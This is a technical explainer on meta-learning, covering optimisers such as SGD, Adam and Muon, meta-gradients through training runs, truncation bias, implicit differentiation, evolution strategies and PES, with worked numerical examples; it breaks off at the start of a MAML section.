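# Learning to Learn: Searching for Optimisers, Architectures and Learning Rules, and Whether Backpropagation Can Be Improved

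## What it means to search for a learner

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, is a branch of machine learning that searches for a way of learning instead of the solution to one task. In ordinary machine learning, a person picks a network, a procedure for changing it and some data, and a computer runs the procedure. Meta-learning adds an outer process that tries variations of the method and keeps those that improve learning. The result may be a rule for changing a network, a network structure, a good starting point or a whole learning algorithm.

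The usual example of a search that produced learners is biological evolution. The genes that build brains varied between animals, and animals whose brains learned useful things left more offspring. The offspring inherited those genes but not what their parents had learned, and over generations animals became better at learning. Researchers have built on this idea since the 1980s, some using artificial evolution and others using the gradient-based methods that train ordinary neural networks.

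### Weights, loss, gradient and training step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The formula turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. A loss function compares the output with the right answer and returns one number, the loss, which is lower for better guesses. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

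The gradient contains one number for each weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient reduces the loss.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and predicts w·x. Suppose w is 0.5, x is 2 and the right answer is 0.95. The prediction is 1.0, and the loss, here the squared error, is 0.05² = 0.0025. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2. It is positive, so w should go down. One training step subtracts a tenth of the gradient from w, which lowers w to 0.48, the prediction to 0.96 and the loss to 0.0001. The tenth is the learning rate, which sets how far w moves for a given gradient.

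Training a real network repeats this step many thousands of times or more. Computing the exact gradient would require the whole training set at every step, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples to get a noisy estimate.

### Three parts of a training step

People say that networks "learn by backpropagation", but the phrase covers three separate things. Backpropagation itself is only the procedure that computes the gradient. Suppose a network has two weights in a row and predicts w₂·(w₁·x). The computer first calculates the prediction, storing the intermediate value w₁·x, and then works backwards from the error. If the loss is the squared error, its derivative with respect to the prediction is twice the error. Multiplying this derivative by w₁·x gives the gradient for w₂, and multiplying it by w₂ and x gives the gradient for w₁. In a deep network, each layer reuses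 the result from the layer above it, which saves computation. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) notes that computing all the partial derivatives takes about as much computation as evaluating the function itself.

The optimiser, or update rule, determines how far to move each weight given the gradient, and whether to take earlier gradients into account. The forward and backward computations both run through an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that somebody chose beforehand.

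Programming libraries keep the parts separate. In the sample code on the *Muon* documentation page for PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library, one call runs the model on an input, another (`backward`) computes the gradient and a third (`step`) changes the weights. A programmer can replace any of them without changing the others. A search can do the same, and meta-learning methods differ mainly in what they replace.

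| Part of training | Usual choice | Kind of search that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A structure that people designed, such as the transformer behind today's language models | Neural architecture search |
| Credit assignment: how much each weight contributed to the error | Backpropagation | Learned backward passes and learned local rules, which use only information near each weight |
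| Update rule | SGD, Adam or Muon | Learned optimisers (small networks that output the weight changes) and searches over short programs |
| Loss | A formula that people wrote | Discovered reinforcement learning rules |
| Starting weights | Random numbers | Learned initialisations |

The distinction matters for any claim that a search has "improved on backpropagation", because most of the successful searches kept backpropagation and changed other parts of the learning system. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) criticised the field for this in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, arguing that many methods meant to learn the learning algorithm still contained large human-designed components, including backpropagation, that the search could not change.

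### SGD, Adam and Muon as formulas

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the rule from the example above. Write θ for the weights, g for the gradient on the current batch, η for the learning rate and t for the step number:

```
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·gₜ
```

SGD has an obvious weakness. Every weight gets the same learning rate, though gradients for some weights may be thousands of times larger than for others. Kingma and Ba's Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and divides the first by the square root of the second:

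```
mₜ = β₁·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·gₜ
vₜ = β₂·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)·gₜ²
m′ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)        v′ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·m′ₜ / (√v′ₜ + ε)
```

The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a tiny ε that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on, and the third line corrects for that.

For the single weight at 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2, the first step gives m = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and v = 0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004. The correction turns these into 0.2 and 0.04. The ratio of 0.2 to the square root of 0.04 is 1, so the weight moves by exactly the learning rate, 0.001, to 0.499. If the gradient had been 20, the weight would still have moved by 0.001, whereas SGD's step would have been a hundred times longer than its step for 0.2. If the gradient of 0.2 is followed by one of −0.1, the corrected averages become about 0.042 and 0.025, the ratio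 falls to 0.27, and the weight keeps going down, but by only 0.00027. Kingma and Ba call this ratio a signal-to-noise ratio. The steps shrink when successive gradients have opposite signs. They also show that a step rarely exceeds the learning rate by much, so a sensible learning rate is easy to guess in advance.

Adam was the standard optimiser for about a decade, usually in a version called AdamW that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but people were still arguing about its details. In the example, the correction in the third line reduces the first step from about 0.0032 to 0.001. According to *Adam Simplified* (2025), this correction amounts to a hidden learning-rate schedule. When β₁ equals β₂, which the paper finds is the best setting for language models, the correction brings no benefit and can do harm unless the trainer sets a suitable schedule. If a line that nearly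 everyone copied for ten years is unnecessary, hand design has probably left other possibilities unexplored.

Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced, starts from a different observation. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a grid of numbers that transforms a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Adam treats the grid as one long list. Muon keeps it as a matrix:

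```
Bₜ = μ·Bₜ₋₁ + Gₜ
Oₜ = NS(Bₜ)
Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η·Oₜ
```

G is the gradient in matrix form, and B is the momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients. NS stands for the Newton-Schulz iteration, which makes the momentum matrix nearly orthogonal. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along certain perpendicular directions. In an orthogonal matrix they all equal 1. Momentum matrices usually have a few large singular values and many small ones, so an ordinary step changes the network mostly along a few directions. Muon takes an about equally long step in every direction that the momentum contains.

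Newton-Schulz avoids computing the singular values exactly, which would be slow. It scales the matrix so that its singular values lie between 0 and 1, then repeatedly applies a polynomial built from matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very fast. The textbook choice is p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. Each round changes every singular value x to p(x) and leaves the directions unchanged. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.199, then 0.385, 0.689, 0.965 and 1.000, so five rounds are enough. Very small values need more. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) calculate in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* that any value below about 0.003 is still under 0.1 after five rounds. They also found that typical singular values shrink as models grow, steeply in some of the last layers, so very large models may need more rounds or better polynomials. DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, uses ten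 rounds.

PyTorch's default polynomial for Muon has the coefficients 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315. Jordan and colleagues found these with a small numerical search, after noticing that singular values anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm to training. So even the leading hand-designed optimiser was designed partly by a search over three numbers. Muon also doesn't fully replace Adam, since PyTorch recommends it only for the matrices in the hidden layers and AdamW for the other parameters.

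Any search for an update rule now has to beat Muon. In August 2026 the most capable language models with disclosed optimisers all used Muon, a variant of it or AdamW, with Muon well ahead, according to *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026). Do, Dereich and Jentzen also prove that Muon can fail on a problem that SGD solves, finding the average of a set of random numbers. With one weight, orthogonalising the momentum leaves little more than its sign. If the data are skewed, the gradient near the right answer may be slightly positive most of the time and occasionally strongly negative. SGD averages these gradients, but Muon responds mostly to how often each sign occurs, so it settles on the wrong value for almost every batch size, although the error shrinks as the batch grows. Good behaviour on a textbook problem evidently does not predict which optimiser will train a large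 model best, which is a reason to judge update rules by training networks with them.

### The two-level problem

Testing a rule this way takes two nested processes. The inner loop is an ordinary training run, in which one network learns one task. The outer loop changes how the inner loop learns. The quantities that the outer loop adjusts are the meta-parameters, φ. Write U for an update rule that depends on φ, τ for a task, p(τ) for the distribution from which the tasks come, and n for the number of inner training steps, the horizon. The problem is then:

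```
minimise over φ:   J(φ) = E[ L(θₙ ; τ) ],    τ drawn from p(τ)
where              θₜ = U(θₜ₋₁, gₜ ; φ),     t = 1, …, n
```

The goal is to find the φ that gives the lowest expected loss after n steps of training, averaged over the tasks. In an architecture search, φ describes the structure of the network and enters the loss directly. Some searches, such as Kirsch and Schmidhuber's, add up the losses during training instead of using only the last one, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final result.

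Tuning a learning rate is a small version of this problem. Kingma and Ba searched a dense grid of learning rates and momentum settings for each optimiser they compared and reported the best results. Their search was an outer loop with a handful of meta-parameters, run on one task at a time. A learned optimiser may have thousands of meta-parameters, which is too many for a grid search, so the outer loop has to use either some form of evolution or a meta-gradient, the gradient of inner-loop performance with respect to φ.

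In the one-weight network, the best learning rate depends heavily on the tasks and the horizon. A step of SGD multiplies the network's error by 1 − 2ηx². Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, x = 2 and x = 1, that start from the same error, and φ is just the learning rate η. The ideal rate for x = 2 is 0.125, which removes the error in a single step. For x = 1 it is 0.5, which would multiply the loss on the other task by nine. The rate that minimises the average loss after one step is η ≈ 0.147, which cuts the loss to 3% of its starting value for x = 2 and to 50% for x = 1. For two steps the best rate is 0.176, and for very long runs it approaches 0.2.

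The outer loop finds the learning rate that works best for these tasks at this horizon, which may not be best for others. A rule with thousands of meta-parameters has many more ways to fit the particular conditions of the search than a single learning rate does. Experimenters therefore have to measure meta-generalisation separately, by testing how well a learner works on other tasks, larger models or longer runs.

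### Early attempts, 1987 to 2001

Schmidhuber (1987), in the Technical University of Munich diploma thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should therefore treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. The methods for improving those strategies could themselves be improved, and so on. Schmidhuber built a simple programming language that could extend itself and put it under evolutionary pressure. He acknowledged that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers of the day were far too weak to make one likely.

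Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a more modest idea that proved easier to test. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* treats the rule for changing a connection between neurons as a function with adjustable parameters (φ in modern terms). The function's inputs are local, meaning they are available at that connection, and many neurons share it. Gradient descent or a genetic algorithm (a simple form of artificial evolution) then fits the parameters so that networks using the rule learn to perform tasks. Part of the aim was to find a rule that a brain could use and that could still learn difficult things. *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1995) fitted rules on one set of tasks, tested them on another, and worked out theoretically how well such rules should carry over to new tasks.

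Most outer loops of this period used evolution, which worked only for small models. Two companion papers, *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) and *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), changed that by using ordinary gradient descent as the outer loop, called the supervisory system. The inner loop, called the subordinate system, was a recurrent network, which has a memory because it feeds its internal signals back to itself.

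The method depended on how the training data was arranged. The network received a sequence of examples from one unknown function, then a sequence from a different function, and so on. At each step it got a new input together with the right answer to the previous one, and had to predict the answer to the new input. Because the function kept changing, the network could not do well by storing any one function in its weights. It had to infer the current function from the last few examples. Gradient descent on the weights, over many such sequences, therefore improved how the network learned. After this meta-training the weights stayed fixed, and the learning took place in the network's changing internal signals.

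Simple recurrent networks failed at this, but the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, succeeded. Its memory cells can hold a value unchanged over many steps. It learned any of the sixteen true-or-false functions of two inputs in about ten examples. A version with 5,373 weights learned any function from a set of two-variable quadratics with random coefficients in 35 examples. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative learning algorithm that performed comparably.

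Younger and colleagues then found that the network for the sixteen functions represented each one with a four-digit binary code, so learning meant finding the right entry in a list. For another family of functions with three adjustable parameters, the memory cells held three continuous values. Both solutions are sensible, but each suits only one family of tasks, and Younger and colleagues noted that the binary code could work only for small sets of functions. Kirsch and Schmidhuber later traced this specialisation to a mismatch in size. In a recurrent network of N neurons, the learning algorithm is stored in about N² weights, while whatever the network learns on a new task has to fit into about N internal signals. Because the weights have so much more capacity, they tend to store facts about the training tasks.

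The outer loop also had to process many examples. Meta-training on the quadratic functions took 25,000 passes over 128 sequences of 100 to 1,000 examples each, or between 0.3 and 3 billion examples in total. The resulting learner then needed 35 examples.

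## How the outer loop learns from an inner training run

After each inner run, the outer loop must determine which change to the meta-parameters φ would have lowered the loss. Differentiating through the whole run gives the exact answer, but it takes a lot of computation, and for long runs the result is often useless. Other methods differentiate only part of the run or only its end point, or compare runs with slightly different φ without differentiating.

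### Differentiating the whole run

Each step of an inner run starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the whole run is one long computation. Backpropagation can carry errors back through it, from the final loss through every weight update to φ. Researchers call this unrolling the run.

Take one weight θ with the inner loss θ²/2, starting at θ = 1, and let φ be the learning rate η. The gradient of the loss is θ itself, so each step of SGD multiplies θ by 1 − η. After a horizon of n steps:

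```
θₙ = (1 − η)ⁿ
final loss = (1 − η)²ⁿ / 2
meta-gradient = −n·(1 − η)²ⁿ⁻¹
```

The best learning rate is η = 1, which reaches the minimum in one step. An outer loop that starts at η = 0.1 should raise η, and one that starts at η = 2.5 should lower it.

| Learning rate | θ changes each step by a factor of | Meta-gradient, n = 10 | Meta-gradient, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −0.00000008 |
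| 2.5 | −1.5 | about 22,000 | about 10³⁷ |

All four meta-gradients have the right sign, but only one has a usable size. Suppose the outer loop subtracts a hundredth of the meta-gradient from η. With η = 0.1 and ten steps, η rises to 0.1135, which is a sensible change. With a hundred steps it hardly moves, because the meta-gradient has vanished. With η = 2.5 and ten steps, the meta-gradient has exploded and η jumps to about −220. At the same η, a few steps beyond n = 100, the meta-gradient is too large for the 32-bit format that most training software uses.

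Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, wrote out the same derivative for a network with many weights:

```
meta-gradient = −Σᵢ gₙ · (I − ηHₙ₋₁) ··· (I − ηHᵢ₊₁) · gᵢ ,    i = 0, …, n − 1
```

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Term i is the effect of the learning rate at step i on the final loss, and the product in the middle accounts for how the later steps change that effect. In the one-weight example, H is 1 and all n terms are equal, so the learning rate has the same effect on the final loss at every step.

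With only one or two meta-parameters, the outer loop can avoid the backward pass by tracking u, the derivative of the current weight with respect to η, during the run. In the example, u starts at 0 and each step replaces it with (1 − η)·u − θ. At η = 0.1, after two steps, u is −1.8 and θ is 0.81, so the meta-gradient for n = 2 is their product, −1.458. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) tuned a learning rate and a momentum setting this way in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. The method stores nothing from earlier steps, but its computation grows with the number of meta-parameters, so an outer loop with thousands of them needs the backward pass.

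### The memory bill

A backward pass needs the intermediate values of the computation it differentiates. Storing them all for a whole training run would take terabytes even for a small network that learns to read handwritten digits, according to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. The usual remedy is checkpointing, in which the program saves the weights and the optimiser's running averages at each inner step and recomputes everything else when the backward pass reaches that step. A model with a billion weights under Adam still needs three billion numbers per checkpoint, or 12 gigabytes, so a thousand steps take 12 terabytes.

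Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, keeps only a few checkpoints and recovers the other training states by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. It splits a run of n steps into k segments, saves the start of each, and then repeats this inside each segment, working from the last to the first. Storage is proportional to k·logₖ(n), and the computation equals 1 + logₖ(n) training runs. For a thousand steps and k = 10, that is about 30 checkpoints and four runs. The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, so training has to be deterministic, with the same batches in the same order.

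In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) instead reduced the memory needed to differentiate a single inner step. That step already contains a backward pass. To carry an error vector v back through the step, the outer loop needs the product of v and the Hessian. Standard software computes this product by running backpropagation on the inner backward pass, which requires also storing that pass's intermediate values.

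MixFlow-MG uses the symmetry of the Hessian H, which means that v·H contains the same numbers as H·v. H·v is the rate at which the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction v. For example, if the loss is θ₁²·θ₂ and the weights are 1 and 2, the gradient is (4, 1). Raising θ₁ by 0.001 changes the gradient to about (4.004, 1.002), so H·v is (4, 2) for v = (1, 0). A program can compute this rate forwards, alongside the gradient, and discard the intermediate values as it goes. The meta-gradient is still exact.

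Kemaev and colleagues tested MixFlow-MG on transformer language models with three kinds of meta-parameter: a learning rate for each weight, the starting weights, and a network that decides how much each training example counts. The memory for intermediate values fell by about 75% in four-fifths of the configurations and by more than 90% in the best ones. Each outer step also ran up to 25% faster. The memory reduction grows with the number of layers, because the standard method keeps a buffer for every layer and MixFlow-MG keeps only one. For the largest models, with up to 16 billion weights, it was about tenfold on graphics chips and 23- to 25-fold on Google's TPU chips.

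The checkpoints remain, however, and grow with the horizon. The main tests used horizons of only two to eight steps, so MixFlow-MG helps more with large inner models than with long inner runs. That still covers important cases, such as Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule found by an outer loop that followed meta-gradients.

### Chaotic inner runs

Even with unlimited memory, an exact meta-gradient can point in a useless direction. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces this to a product of Jacobians. The Jacobian of a training step is the matrix that describes how each weight after the step depends on each weight before it. For SGD it is I − ηH, which in the one-weight example is the number 1 − η. The product grows exponentially with the horizon if the Jacobians mostly stretch differences, and vanishes if they mostly shrink them.

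In the example with η = 2.5, the loss and the meta-gradient both explode, so the meta-gradient at least correctly indicates that the run failed. Chaotic training is harder to handle because two runs with almost the same φ quickly drift apart, yet both end with a reasonable loss. Plotted against φ, the final loss follows a gentle trend covered in small, steep jags, and the meta-gradient measures the slope of the jag at the current φ rather than the slope of the trend.

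Metz and colleagues' 2018 paper shows how the jags arise. Its example loss, (w − 4)(w − 3)w², has a shallow valley at w = 0 and a deeper one near 3.6, and the optimiser starts to the left of both. With low momentum it stops in the shallow valley. With somewhat more it reaches the deeper one, and with more still it swings between the two before settling in one. The final loss therefore jumps at certain momentum values, and longer runs make the jumps sharper. Real networks behave similarly. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam at a hundred learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed, and got drastically different networks.

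A learned optimiser has the same problem. In the 2021 paper, the loss as a function of the optimiser's own weights, φ, was smooth for short runs but jagged in places for longer ones. Metz and colleagues chose this example from ten candidates to show the instability. Many other directions were flat, so only some regions of φ are chaotic.

They also tried the standard fixes on a simulated walking robot, where the outer loop differentiated through 400 steps of physics. The raw gradient never produced a useful way of walking. Clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, didn't help at any setting. Cutting the backward pass into short pieces worked, but only for a narrow range of lengths. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that does not differentiate the simulator, easily beat every gradient-based attempt.

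From such results, Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, draws the sweeping conclusion that gradient descent is unfit to produce systems that learn. A chaotic system has a predictability horizon, roughly one divided by the rate at which small differences grow, and beyond it the gradient carries no usable information. Yom argues that learning takes too long to fit within this horizon.

Engstrom and colleagues' experiments count against the general claim. They too found that standard training gave infinite or unhelpful meta-gradients, but then looked for training setups that are not chaotic. Their test trains a network three times, with φ unchanged, changed by a small amount and changed by twice that amount, and checks whether the final weights keep moving in the same direction. Wider networks, a smaller final output and normalising signals before each nonlinear function made training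 smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. Gradient descent on φ then found a learning-rate schedule for an image classifier that matched the result of a grid search.

The predictability horizon evidently depends on the training setup, and a careful experimenter can lengthen it. This is harder when the outer loop is searching for an optimiser, because the search tries many bad optimisers, which tend to make training unstable.

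### Truncation and short-horizon bias

The solution to both problems that takes the least computation is to differentiate through only a few steps. The outer loop can use short inner runs, or it can split a long run into windows of K steps and update φ after each window, using only the steps and losses inside it. The windowed version is called truncated backpropagation through time. Either way, the update leaves out any effect of φ that appears after the short run or window ends.

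In the one-weight example, counting only the last K steps does little harm, because it gives K/n of the true meta-gradient, with the right sign. Wu and colleagues prove that for a single weight, with or without noise, the learning rate that is best for the next step is also best for the whole run. Problems arise when the gradients are noisy and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, as in almost all network training.

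An example with two weights, a and b, shows this. Let the loss be a²/2 + 0.01·b²/2, with a starting at 1 and b at 10, so that each contributes 0.5, and let the gradient for a carry noise with a variance of 1. At a learning rate of 1, b moves 1% of the remaining distance to its minimum at each step, but a only follows the noise, and its share of the loss stays at 0.5 on average. At a rate of 0.02, a settles close to its minimum, where its share of the loss averages 0.005, but b moves only 0.02% of the remaining distance per step.

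The small learning rate gives a lower loss throughout the first 300 steps, ending at 0.45 against 0.50. If the large rate is then cut to 0.02 and both runs continue for another 150 steps, the run that began with the large rate drops to 0.007, while the other is still at 0.42. An outer loop that compared the two rates at any point in the first 300 steps would have picked the wrong one.

Wu and colleagues ran a version with a thousand weights for 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the whole run reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for a greedy schedule chosen by looking one step ahead. They then tuned learning-rate schedules for a small digit-recognition network. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for a horizon of 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one tuned for 20,000, though the gap in classification errors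 was smaller.

Truncation windows have the same bias. Metz and colleagues (2018) used an outer loop to tune Adam's learning rate, starting near the best value. With short windows, the outer loop lowered the rate and made training worse. The sum of the truncated gradients tended to point in the opposite direction from the true gradient.

### Using only the end point

Some meta-parameters change where training ends up, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. For these the outer loop can ignore the path. At the end of training the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the penalty strength λ changes slightly, the final weights w* must shift by just enough to keep that gradient at zero, which gives:

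```
dw*/dλ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂w∂λ
```

Implicit differentiation calculates how the best weight changes with a hyperparameter λ. For a single weight w, the derivative is minus the mixed derivative of the training loss (with respect to w and λ) divided by the Hessian. For example, if the training loss is (w − 1)²/2 + λw²/2 and λ is 0.25, the best weight is 1/(1 + λ) = 0.8, the Hessian is 1 + λ = 1.25, and the mixed derivative is w, which is 0.8. The formula gives −0.8/1.25 = −0.64, the same as differentiating 1/(1 + λ) directly.

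Inverting the Hessian of a real network is out of the question, so Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, approximate the inverse with a series:

```
H⁻¹ ≈ α·[ I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + … ]
```

With H = 1.25 and α = 0.5, one, two and three terms give 0.5, 0.69 and 0.76, approaching the correct 0.8. Lorraine and colleagues show that each extra term is equivalent to differentiating through one more step of SGD around the final weights. Memory use stays constant because every term reuses those weights. Their method tuned about 1.7 million settings of a small language model in under a fifth of the time that Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, took to tune seven, and it produced a better model. When they used 50 validation images to tune a separate penalty for each of more than 50 million weights, the method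 reached perfect validation accuracy but much lower test accuracy, because the outer loop had overfitted the validation images.

Lorraine and colleagues note that the method does not readily apply to optimiser settings, and the one-weight example shows why. Training with any learning rate η between 0 and 2 converges to θ = 0, so the end point does not depend on η and its derivative with respect to η is zero. The final loss depends on η only because real runs stop before they converge.

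Starting weights raise a similar difficulty, since the longer the inner run, the less its result depends on them. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) restores the dependence by adding a penalty, (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖², which ties the final weights w to the starting weights w₀. The derivative of the result with respect to the start is then (I + H/λ)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the loss without the penalty, and computing it takes no more memory than a single inner gradient. For the loss w²/2 and λ = 1, the run ends halfway between the starting point and zero, so the derivative is 0.5. Implicit differentiation still needs an inner run that settles at one point, which a chaotic run does not do.

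### Evolution strategies

An outer loop can also estimate the meta-gradient without differentiating anything. Evolution strategies (ES) add a small random perturbation ε to φ, train, record the loss J, and do the same with −ε. With m runs in pairs, and perturbations of standard deviation σ, the estimate is:

```
ĝ = 1/(m·σ²) · Σ ε·[ J(φ + ε) − J(φ − ε) ],    summed over the m/2 pairs
```

In the one-weight example with η = 0.1 and n = 10, a single pair of runs with ε = σ = 0.01 uses learning rates of 0.11 and 0.09, which give final losses of 0.0486 and 0.0758. The difference divided by 0.02 is −1.36, close to the exact derivative of −1.35. Each run needs to store only its current weights, and different machines can do different runs.

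The perturbations also smooth the outer objective. On average, ES returns the slope of a blurred J, whose value at each φ is the average of J over neighbouring values. Metz and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a wide bowl plus a fast ripple, 0.1·sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, where w sets the speed of the ripple. At w = 100 the ripple's slope reaches 3.2, while the bowl's slope at x = 5 is only 0.1. Blurring with σ = 0.3 shrinks the ripple by a factor of about 10²⁰ and leaves the bowl's slope unchanged.

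One could also estimate the blurred slope by averaging exact gradients at randomly perturbed points, but each sample would include the ripple's steep slope, and it would take a great many samples for these slopes to cancel out. ES uses only the heights of the curve, which the ripple changes by at most 0.1. In general, if J always lies between 0 and M and there is one meta-parameter, the slope of the blurred curve cannot exceed about 0.4·M/σ, however jagged J is.

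How much this matters depends on how chaotic the runs have become. In the 2018 paper, the averaged exact gradients at first had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES. As the learned optimiser improved, their variance grew until it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, while that of ES stayed constant. Metz and colleagues combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

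Yom made the same comparison on a chaotic rule that repeatedly stretches and recombines an interval, and whose true long-run derivatives are known and small. Over 10,000 steps, the sampled estimate converged slowly, while backpropagation's estimate grew towards infinity.

Smoothing does not help when the loss itself explodes. At η = 2.5 and n = 100 the final loss is about 8 × 10³⁴ and the ES estimate is similarly huge, so outer loops usually cap the estimate as well. ES also gets worse as the dimension d of φ grows, because a random direction in a large space contains only a small part of the gradient. By Yom's calculation, the best achievable gain per step shrinks like 1/d, and the number of noisy measurements needed to find the gradient grows like d². This is one reason to keep learned optimisers small, and the one in the 2018 paper had about a thousand weights.

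### Persistent evolution strategies

ES on full inner runs is slow because φ changes only once per run. Running ES on windows of K steps updates φ more often, but has the same bias as any other truncation. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) removed the bias with a small change to the algorithm.

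In persistent evolution strategies (PES), each of the m runs keeps its own weights from one window to the next, together with a running total ξ of all the perturbations that it has received. In each window, run i draws a new perturbation εᵢ, trains for K steps with φ + εᵢ and records its loss Lᵢ. Then:

```
ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + εᵢ
ĝ = 1/(m·σ²) · Σᵢ ξᵢ·Lᵢ
```

The outer loop updates φ with ĝ, and every run continues from where it stopped. Windowed ES multiplies the loss by εᵢ alone, so it measures only how φ in the current window affected the current loss. The loss also depends on how φ affected the weights in earlier windows, and multiplying by the sum of the run's perturbations so far includes those effects.

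The one-weight example can be split into two windows of one step each, with η = 0.1 and only the loss after the second step counted. The derivative of that loss with respect to the learning rate in the first window is −0.729, and the derivative with respect to the learning rate in the second is the same. On average, windowed ES gives −0.729, while PES gives the sum, −1.458, which is the true meta-gradient.

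Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for a smoothed loss, and for the true loss if it is quadratic. The proof assumes that φ stays fixed during the run. In practice φ changes after every window, so the earlier part of each run used an outdated φ. The outer loop needs small steps to limit the resulting error. The running total also becomes noisier as it includes more perturbations. In a test on a small language model, dividing a text of 10,000 characters into more windows first reduced the variance and then increased it steadily.

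Their comparison of the resources each method needs shows what PES gains. Below, F and B are the amounts of computation in the forward and backward passes for one inner step, S is the size of the inner state (the weights and the optimiser's averages), and P is the number of meta-parameters.

| Method | Computation per outer update | Memory | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating the whole run | n·(F + B) | n·S | Yes |
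| Differentiating one window | K·(F + B) | K·S | No |
| ES on whole runs | m·n·F | m·S | Yes, for the smoothed loss |
| ES on one window | m·K·F | m·S | No |
| PES | m·K·F | m·(S + P) | Yes, for the smoothed loss |

Vicol and colleagues meta-trained a learned optimiser on inner runs of 1,000 steps with windows of four steps. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) reached lower losses than windowed evolution strategies (ES) and varied less between attempts. When they tuned a learning-rate schedule over 5,000 steps with windows of 10 or 100, windowed ES settled on a poor schedule and PES found a good one. Because neither method needs derivatives, the researchers could also tune for classification accuracy, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

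PES is still the usual choice for learned optimisers. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, used it with 50-step windows in their method ELO, which they applied to Celo2 and other learned optimisers. They point out that PES leaves in place a bias towards the early steps of training. Outer loops commonly start every inner run from fresh weights and draw its length at random, with short runs more likely than long ones, so learned optimisers get little practice on the late steps, where they tend to fail.

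### Trial and selection

The simplest outer loop makes several altered copies of φ, trains with each, keeps the best and repeats. Because it uses only the ranking of the results, exploding losses don't matter. In the one-weight example with η = 2.5 and n = 100, copies at 2.2 and 2.8 both produce astronomical losses, but the loss at 2.2 is smaller, so the search correctly lowers η. With n = 10 and η starting at 0.1, copies at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2 give losses of 0.18, 0.019 and 0.006, so the search moves to 0.2.

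Selection gets little information from each training run because it uses only the run's place in a ranking. With many meta-parameters, nearly all random changes are harmful. Selection is also subject to short-horizon bias, since it favours whatever looks best when the outer loop measures it.

Yom describes another timing problem, which arises when the system being mutated keeps changing its own weights. In a toy simulation, the best copy's capacity to improve peaked at time 0.25, but the copies' performance differed most at around time 1, when the best copy had already lost part of its advantage. Yom proposes judging the copies at the later time and breeding from the winner's state at the earlier one.

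Unlike the other methods, selection works even when φ isn't a list of numbers. A search can change a line of a program or a connection in a network diagram and train with the result, even though adding a small random number to either would make no sense.

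## Learned starting weights and learning inside activations

An outer loop can speed up learning without finding a new update rule. It can find starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent learns a new task in a few steps. It can also train a network with memory to learn new tasks from examples in its input while its weights stay frozen. The learning then happens in the activations, the internal signals the network computes as it runs.

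### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method for learning starting weights, usually called MAML. The meta-parameters φ are the starting weights themselves. For each task τ, the inner loop takes a step of gradient descent on a few examples, and the outer loop measures the loss on other examples from the same task:

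```
θ′ = φ − η·∇L(φ ; τ)
minimise over φ:   J(φ) = E[ L(θ′ ; τ) ]
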